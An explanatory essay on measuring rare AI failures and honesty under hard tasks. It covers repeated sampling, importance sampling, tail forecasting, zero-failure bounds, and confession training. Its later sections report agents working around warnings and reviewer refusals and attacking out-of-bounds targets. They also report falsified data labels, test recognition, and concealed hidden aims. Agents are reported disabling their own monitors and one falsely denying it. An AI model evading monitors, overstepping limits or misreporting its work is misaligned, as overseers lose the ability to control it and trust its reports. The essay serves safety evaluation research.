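A model can fail even when nobody attacks it, because it normally picks each word partly at random. The same request might produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. Most safety tests collect only one or a few answers per request, so they would usually miss that failure. If safety training mainly makes harmful answers rarer, a model could score almost perfectly on such a test and still fail regularly once millions of people use it.

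### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior goes undetected when a model answers each request only once. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak, to five small open models that had been through safety training. Each model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, and then 10,000 times at a temperature of 1.0, where it picks words at random according to its own probabilities. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

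| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B failed on five requests when it answered each one once and on about 232 when it answered each one 10,000 times. Some of this increase comes from a change in how the model picked words. For the single answer it always picked the most likely word, which can make a request look safe even if it produces harmful answers a third of the time when words are sampled at random. But the number of failed requests kept rising as the researchers collected more answers, so repetition also contributed.

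Errors by the automated judge could also inflate these figures, as in tests of repeated attacks, but Olmo's result limits how much. If errors were equally likely on every request, an error rate above about one in 50,000 would have pushed Olmo's share past 17.9%. Judge errors could therefore explain Llama's 74% only if the judge misclassified Llama's refusals far more often than Olmo's. However, an answer did not have to be very harmful to count. One that counted warned that forging identity documents is illegal, then offered general steps.

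The number of answers also changed which model looked safer. On a subset of 100 requests with 100 answers each, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 11% and Qwen2.5-7B on 17%. On the full set, the order reversed after 1,000 answers per request, and by 10,000 Llama had failed on more requests. The curves crossed because more of Llama's requests had a small chance of failure, which can also make curves cross under repeated attack. The table counts a request that fails once in 10,000 answers the same as one that fails half the time, so Llama would not necessarily give more harmful answers in total.

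Excluding the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the newer models in the table did better, from Llama-3.1-8B in mid-2024 to Olmo-3-7B in late 2025. This is some evidence that training can reduce rare failures as well as common ones. But the four remaining models come from four developers, so the comparison shows little about progress at any one of them.

### Small changes in wording

The study cannot show directly what safety training did, because it did not include the same models without that training. Training cannot remove an answer altogether, since a model at this temperature gives every possible answer some probability, so what matters is whether that probability becomes small enough to ignore. For one question about demeaning someone because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would answer harmfully about once in 200 billion tries, which is rare enough to ignore. When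 they reworded the question slightly, the estimate rose to about one in 670.

Such jumps were common. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without adding a disguise or a trick. For each of 100 requests, they collected 100 answers to the original version and 100 to the version they had estimated to be riskiest. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

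A single user is unlikely to hit on the worst of 25 wordings by chance, but a large number of users asking for the same thing will try many of them. The result supports the pessimists' claim that refusal depends heavily on wording. It also means that a hard case can look easy if a test uses only one wording of each request.

### Estimating a probability from a model that fails more often

Collecting 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and even that is too few to measure a failure rate of one in a million. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. It has three steps:

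1. Collect answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often.
2. Have a judge mark each answer as harmful or harmless.
3. Give each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, then add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers.

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the original model gives answer *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the altered model gives it. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. With *k* answers from the altered model,

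estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ *k*) × sum of [*P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

Suppose a request has only two possible harmful answers, A and B, and the original model gives one or the other once in 10,000 tries. The altered model gives each 10% of the time. The table shows what to expect from 500 answers.

| Answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight | Expected number | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
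| A | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 50 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.008% | 10% | 0.0008 | 50 | 0.04 |
| Harmless | 99.99% | 80% | – | 400 | 0 |

The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate of one in 10,000. The estimate would typically be off by about 11%. With 500 answers from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers, and matching the accuracy of importance sampling would take about 860,000 answers. Importance sampling takes far fewer because around 100 of the altered model's 500 answers are harmful, and the weights correct for how much more often it gives harmful answers than the original model does.

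The gain was smaller in practice because real answers come in a great many versions with very uneven weights. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They checked the method against failure counts from 10,000 ordinary answers, leaving out requests for which the count was zero. The check therefore does not cover very low estimates, such as Phi-4's one in 200 billion.

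Importance sampling can also give very inaccurate estimates if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose that in the example it gave answer A 25% of the time but B only 0.01% of the time. About 95% of tests with 500 answers would contain no B, and these would give similar estimates, around a fifth of the true failure rate. In most of the others, B would appear once with a huge weight, and the estimate would be about 16 times too high.

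In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem with a method they tested on events as rare as one in a billion. For events in GPT-2 Small rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of their estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, which is precise enough to tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk. But they chose events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular pieces of text, and their larger model had only about 2.6 billion parameters. The method may work less well for harmful answers, which are harder to define.

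### Predicting the worst of many requests

Even a perfect estimate for every tested request leaves out the requests that nobody tested. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods from shorter records, offers a way to predict the riskiest of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to language models. They first estimated the probability *p* that each test request would produce the unwanted behaviour, and turned it into a score:

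score = −ln(−ln *p*)

The theory predicts that, for the riskiest requests, plotting this score against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high gives a nearly straight line. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 typically fails once in a million answers (*p* = 10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in 1,000 fails once in 10,000 (*p* = 10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest request in 10,000 would fail about once in 460 answers, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could predict these rates from 1,000 requests that had all seemed safe.

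Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 test requests to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test requests, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. Typical requests therefore predicted the riskiest ones poorly, and relying on them usually made the model look safer than it was.

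Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers collected repeated answers and counted those containing a keyword that suggested harm. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability of such an answer would exceed 50%.

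They also tested a setting with no harmful requests. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts, for jobs such as sales or medical assistance, and asked multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average. The error was 14 points on questions where no tested system prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, the cases where a warning would be most useful.

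Angell and colleagues ran a related test with their rewordings. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of requests whose failure probability is at most *t*. The chance that at least one of *n* new requests has a failure probability above *t* is 1 − *F*(*t*)ⁿ. For example, if 99.9% of requests are at or below *t*, that chance is 95% for 3,000 new requests. The researchers estimated *F* from 30% of 7,725 rewordings, and its predictions for the other 70% were accurate.

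This was an easier test than forecasting real use because the "unseen" group contained different versions of the requests in the first group. Angell and colleagues also used the observed shares directly instead of extending a line, so their method cannot predict a risk higher than any in the first group. Both teams assume that future requests will resemble past ones, and Jones and colleagues never forecast beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of requests.

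### One failure in a million

If a model fails once in a million requests and receives a million a day, it will fail once a day on average. By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% on a given day and 99.9% over a week.

How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. One mildly harmful answer a day among a million users may do little damage, although someone who wants such an answer could repeat the request thousands of times. Yang and colleagues are more concerned about AI agents, where a single unlucky run could delete a company's database without anyone intending harm. At a billion runs a day, even a one-in-a-billion failure of that kind would happen about once a day.

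Nobody has published request-by-request estimates for the strongest models like the ones Angell and colleagues made for five small models. Their method requires access to a model's internal workings, which outsiders do not have for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Their results may not carry over to such models, because the five they tested were not only small but also answered single messages and did not reason at length before answering. A lower temperature would also make unlikely answers rarer.

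Anthropic reports averages over many requests. On its standard test of harmful requests, Fable 5.1 gave an unsafe answer 5.33% of the time without a system prompt and 0.47% of the time with the one used on Anthropic's site. The grading is deliberately strict, but by this measure the model fails on requests that involve no attack often enough for an ordinary test to catch it. The average without the system prompt would be about the same whether one request in 20 always failed or every request failed about one time in 20.

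### Failure rates in ordinary use

The closest published counterpart for a leading company's models comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. The table compares how often the oldest and newest of these models failed in real use with their results on Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI built from real requests on which earlier models had misbehaved.

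| Type of content | Failures per 100,000 replies in use, GPT-5 → GPT-5.4 | Failures on the hard test, GPT-5 → GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.1 → 4.6 | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 → 12.3 | 0.9% → 3.4% |
| Hate | 11.4 → 39.0 | 11.7% → 5.7% |
| Harassment | 32.0 → 63.4 | 24.1% → 21.0% |
| Violence | 7.7 → 13.7 | 9.1% → 16.9% |
| Other sexual content | 69.4 → 110.2 | 5.4% → 6.7% |
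| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 15.9 | 1.8% → 2.9% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 → 11.4 | 11.4% → 0.0% |
| Self-harm | 5.6 → 3.7 | 5.1% → 1.3% |

Failures in ordinary use became more common in six of the nine categories. This counts against the assumption that each new model is at least safer on everyday requests, but the models may not be the only cause. The rates also depend on what users ask for, and they often varied as much while a single model was in use as between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed system prompts over the same period.

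The hard test predicted these changes poorly. It showed an improvement for hate and harassment while failures in use rose, and a worsening for violent wrongdoing while failures in use fell. Williams and colleagues got better predictions by having the new model write the next reply in recent conversations. This method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold in these categories, compared with 7 for the hard test.

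Replaying conversations still misses very rare failures. If a model fails once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including a failure. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate afterwards, which would apply the idea behind importance sampling to requests instead of answers.

### What a reported rate of zero means

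A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible rate | Failures this would allow in a million requests |
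|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 500 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that do not appear in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing such evidence, advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. For language models, thoroughness depends largely on the judge. If the judge catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

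The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. On the hard test, GPT-5.4 had no failures for extremism or non-violent wrongdoing, but in real use OpenAI's graders found 4.6 and 11.4 failures per 100,000 replies, respectively. Some of these may be grading errors, but probably not most of the extremism failures, because the same graders found only 0.1 per 100,000 in GPT-5's replies.

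Even on the right kind of request, the rule limits only the average failure rate, not the rate on the worst request. If one request in 1,000 always fails, a test of 300 different requests would miss every such request about 74% of the time. Repeating one request 10,000 times without a failure limits that request's failure rate to about 0.03% but gives no information about the others.

A test result of zero failures is weak evidence that a model has improved on its predecessor. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 55% chance of passing a 6,000-request test without a single failure. A successor that fails once in 10 million will almost certainly pass too. If both pass, the test will show no difference between them, even though the successor fails a thousand times less often.

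## Whether honesty holds when a task is beyond the model

Besides giving harmful advice, a model can fail an ordinary user by making up an answer to a question it can't answer, or by reporting that it finished a task when it didn't. These are the hard cases for honesty, because to be truthful the model has to admit that it doesn't know or that it failed.

### How wrong answers replaced non-answers

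*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) is the best-known study of this problem, though it predates most models that reason at length. It compared 32 models from OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience research project. Some were plain text predictors, while others, including GPT-4, were further trained to follow instructions, and some of these also had safety training.

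The researchers graded sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a list by how hard people expected them to be. For each of these five kinds of task, they looked for a measure that matched people's expectations, such as the number of carried digits in a sum or letters in an anagram. They converted these measures to a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35, and unscrambling a 16-letter word scored about 97.

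Each model got the questions in 15 different wordings. The researchers sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where an avoidant response is one that doesn't answer the question. Larger and more heavily trained models gave more correct answers, but they also avoided far fewer questions, and incorrect answers took up much of the difference. In GPT-4, avoidance almost disappeared. Zhou and colleagues tracked this change with a simple ratio:

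share of failures that are wrong answers = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + avoidant)

Suppose an older model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and avoids 50. Of the 70 questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 20, or 29%. A newer model answers 60 correctly, gets 36 wrong and avoids four, which raises that share to 36 of 40, or 90%. The newer model answers twice as many questions correctly, but someone who trusts every answer would act on 36 wrong ones instead of 20.

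Avoiding an answer would help most on the hardest questions, where models are most often wrong, but avoidance rarely rose with difficulty as fast as errors did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training had penalized answers that hedged or looked uncertain.

However, some of the avoidance that disappeared was not honest. Plain text predictors often avoided a question by producing text that could not count as an answer. When the trained models avoided a question, they more often said they didn't know. The study is therefore stronger evidence that users lost a warning sign than that models became less honest.

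The models made errors even on the easiest questions. None of Meta's models got 60% of them right, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The main exception was GPT-4's almost perfect performance on easier science questions. In a separate experiment, people checking the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct, and they were reliable only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams.

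The scale measures how hard questions are for people, so gains on hard questions and few on easy ones don't necessarily contradict the pessimistic view. A short sum that a model gets wrong is a hard case for that model, and an especially troublesome one because nobody would think to check it.

### What later models changed

Zhou and colleagues left out models that use outside tools or reason at length, and these abilities are two of the main changes in models since the study. In a follow-up document, they collected examples of the same problems in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a large Llama 3.1 model. The examples show that the problems still occurred in late 2024, but not how common they were.

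Models have since improved enough on some subjects that they make few errors. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that all five scored close to the maximum. On the hardest questions, though, models from different families made identical mistakes, mostly where the answer required reasoning about probabilities or where scientific knowledge was still changing. Checking one model's answer against another's would have missed those errors.

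The trade-off between answering and declining remains. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, a milder form of the change that Zhou and colleagues described.

A model may fail to decline a question even when it has the information it needs to do so. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Google's small Gemma 2-2B model about things that don't exist, such as the capital of an invented country. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activations separated obviously invented names from real ones without error. Yet on a set that also included more plausible inventions, the model made up answers about 70% of the time.

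Galeone and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's activations, the list of 2,304 numbers that makes up its internal state at each step. A direction is a particular pattern of changes to those numbers. One direction distinguishes invented names from real ones, and another makes the model refuse. The two were about 83 degrees apart, so a strong signal along one had little effect along the other. When the researchers pushed the activations in a direction partway between them, the model refused 73% of questions about obvious inventions and 60% of those about plausible ones, and it wrongly refused fewer than 2% of questions about real things.

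The angle was almost the same before and after instruction training, and the pattern held in four small models from three families. In at least these models, some made-up answers do not come from a lack of information, so better training could in principle prevent them.

The evidence on factual accuracy in leading models is encouraging. In OpenAI's test on conversations flagged for errors, GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was widest at settings where the models answer quickly with little reasoning. But the test counts errors without distinguishing a model that knows more from one that declines to answer more often, so it doesn't settle whether these models admit ignorance more often.

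### GPT-6 Astra on tasks it cannot finish

Honesty is easier to test when the truth is in the model's own record of its work. OpenAI therefore gave Astra and Sol tasks where something had gone wrong or a restriction blocked the work. It ran these tests without the instructions and safeguards that its products normally add. The table gives failure rates at the highest reasoning setting.

| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relation to Astra's training |
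|---|---|---|---|
| Not admitting that the search tool was unavailable | 77.8% | 1.6% | Not stated |
| Working around a warning | 64% | 19% | Built after training |
| Working around an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% | Built after training |
| Attacking a planted shortcut | 55.4% | 0% | No training aimed at it |

Sol also misreported its coding work four times as often as Astra, on tasks chosen to bring out dishonesty.

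The figures for the search tool come from a slightly revised version of the test. In the first version, Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's, while the revised figures imply a ratio of nearly 50. Astra's rate is so close to zero that small changes to the test can change the ratio a lot. When OpenAI gave Astra a time budget instead of the highest reasoning setting, its rate rose to between 2.5% and 3.3%, which is still far below Sol's. However, the test is simple, because the model only has to mention an obstacle it has just met.

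Astra did worst on warnings, such as messages denying access to a file or service. The right response was to stop, but Astra looked for a way around the restriction in nearly one run in five. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and the product's other safeguards would probably have stopped many of the attempts. The smaller GPT-6 Sol improved only modestly on its predecessor in this test.

The planted shortcuts come closest to testing what a model does when a task is beyond it. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises in which a model proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. It then planted a second copy of the text in a nearby system that was out of bounds. Reaching this copy was easier than solving the problem. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs, but it never tried the shortcut.

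That is a large improvement on a very hard case, and it seems to have come from general training. OpenAI penalized cheating and unauthorized actions on other tasks but says it did not build training exercises around planted shortcuts. It designed the test after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while working on problems of this kind. Because earlier models' misconduct inspired the test, it may make a newer model look better than it is.

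The tests on warnings and on the automatic reviewer's refusals offer another check, because OpenAI built both after Astra's training ended. That training could not have included the tests, though it may have included similar situations.

### Unstated limits and recognizable tests

Astra took none of the planted shortcuts, but OpenAI warns that this does not mean it would respect every boundary. The test covered two kinds of planted system in unusually difficult exercises, and the result puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for similar cases.

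Results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI published with its own, justify the warning. The institute simulated difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply.

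Astra also had more trouble with unstated limits than with explicit ones when it ran as the always-on agent dots. It passed all 17 cases in which someone explicitly changed its permissions partway through a task. In another test, it had to infer its limits from records and context over a series of tasks, and it overstepped them in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of these violations was severe. Restrictions therefore seem harder for the model to follow when nobody has stated them.

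A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs and sometimes repeated the false claims when questioned. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. At Astra's rate, a test of only 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of catching no falsification.

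But in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. The AI news publication Transformer likewise argued that it is hard to know whether Astra is safe or just knew it was being graded. OpenAI says that a test in which a model reasons about its grading can be treated like a test it saw in training.

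Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Astra often considered whether the AI Security Institute's exercises were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it concluded they weren't real, the results overstate the danger.

To test the models on something closer to ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Both models wrote the next part of each task while another model simulated the software tools. A monitor then looked for misconduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 tasks for Sol and 34 for Astra, a drop of 53%. Less serious flags fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, with decreases in deception and concealed uncertainty.

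These improvements are much smaller than those on most of the purpose-built tests. Training may have worked best on the kinds of failure OpenAI was looking for, or Astra may have more easily recognized the purpose-built tests as tests. When OpenAI left out replayed tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned being tested, serious flags still fell by about 57%.

Another weakness of the replay is that OpenAI's monitor judged misconduct from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its misconduct was harder to see. This would also affect the analysis that left out recognized tests, since Astra might recognize a test without writing that it had.

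### Training a model to admit mistakes

If a model's reasoning becomes less revealing, researchers can instead ask the model what it has done, but this works only if it answers honestly. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether training a model to admit small mistakes would make it admit something more serious.

The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations, two for each of 385 school-level questions. The model answered the question correctly in one conversation and falsely in the other. The next message asked whether that answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly.

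The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden aim. For example, an assistant booking flights had secret instructions to use one airline even when it was far more expensive. The instructions also told the model to keep the aim confidential. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had been pursuing a hidden aim, and asked the same question after runs without one. They scored the answers with a standard measure called F1:

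precision = true admissions ÷ all admissions

recall = true admissions ÷ all runs with a hidden aim

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden aim, so it scored 0. The trained version scored 0.98 because it almost always confessed when it had one and almost never when it didn't. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. The training did not stop the model from pursuing the aim.

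In this case, training on easy examples improved behaviour on much harder ones. The training conversations had two questions and two answers, while the test tasks ran for 20 to 150 turns and contained direct instructions to conceal. The effect should not have carried over so far if safety training taught only surface patterns, as the pessimistic view holds.

It depended, however, on what the model could recognize as a mistake. Li and colleagues repeated the training with very difficult expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, choosing ones that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. They took that consistency to mean that the model held the wrong answer to be true and the correct one false. They then compared two ways of training the model to answer when asked whether its response had been true.

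| The model's response | Admission matched to the truth | Admission matched to the model's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Its usual wrong answer | "No, it was false" | "Yes, it was true" |
| The correct answer | "Yes, it was true" | "No, it was false" |

Most of the effect on hidden aims disappeared when the admissions were matched to the truth. Much of it returned when they were matched to the model's belief instead, even though this taught the model to call wrong answers correct and correct answers wrong. The effect also largely disappeared when the model learned only to admit that answers supplied by the researchers were false, without learning to produce those answers itself.

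This is probably because honesty means reporting what one's own information shows. When a question is beyond the model's knowledge, it has no information that its answer is wrong. Training it to say the answer is wrong teaches it to repeat someone else's judgment and gives it no practice in disclosing what it knows. However, the model can report a hidden aim, because the aim is in its instructions.

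This is a problem for the view that training should concentrate on the hardest cases. For refusal, a developer can collect requests on which a model fails and teach it the right response. For honesty, the hardest questions may be poor training material, because the "right" admission contradicts the model's own information. Developers may do better to train on mistakes that the model can recognize and rely on the habit of admitting them to generalize to harder questions. This approach also doesn't require the developer to know the truth, which helps as models answer questions that people can't check, but it does require some way of finding out what the model believes.

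A perfectly honest model would still give wrong answers to questions beyond its knowledge. If asked whether such an answer was true, it would sincerely say yes. It can honestly report uncertainty, if it has any, but Li and colleagues did not train for that.

The main result also warrants caution. It comes from one model, which was given its hidden aims in written instructions. A model that acquired an aim through training might not be able to describe it. The method also reduced how often GPT-4.1 followed its standing instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, from 72% to 61%. Some of the confessions may therefore reflect weaker obedience to the order to keep quiet. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause.

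### Two agents and a shelved model

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its own agents had weakened the systems that monitored them during routine coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent turned off alerts to the security team, treating an unrelated earlier instruction as a reason to do so. The other removed its monitor while moving a program, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the first agent's model as GPT-6.1 Sol and the second's as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

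The Astra case is consistent with the test results. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI looked for serious misconduct, such as disabling a monitor, and flagged Astra about once in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a company that runs agents on tens of thousands of tasks should expect such cases. Two incidents can't show whether the behaviour has become more or less common, because OpenAI found them in an unknown number of tasks.

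They do show what the remaining failures can look like. ABC News reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then read ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. This resembles the AI Security Institute's results, where Astra overstepped mostly when the instructions didn't state a limit. The false denial is harder to explain as a misreading. The agent had considered the monitor earlier, so it probably had the information to answer truthfully, although it may have lost track of what it had done. OpenAI suggested the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

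A week before the first incident, OpenAI had abandoned the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) says OpenAI had designed it to carry out more complex tasks with less human help. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Kanchwala (2026) says in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model fell short because it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorized scope and one of reporting the actions it had taken.

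Those are two of the areas where GPT-6 Astra had improved most over GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gains did not automatically carry over even to a close successor. OpenAI's tests caught the decline before release. The version OpenAI released, GPT-6.2 Astra, still left known obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did.
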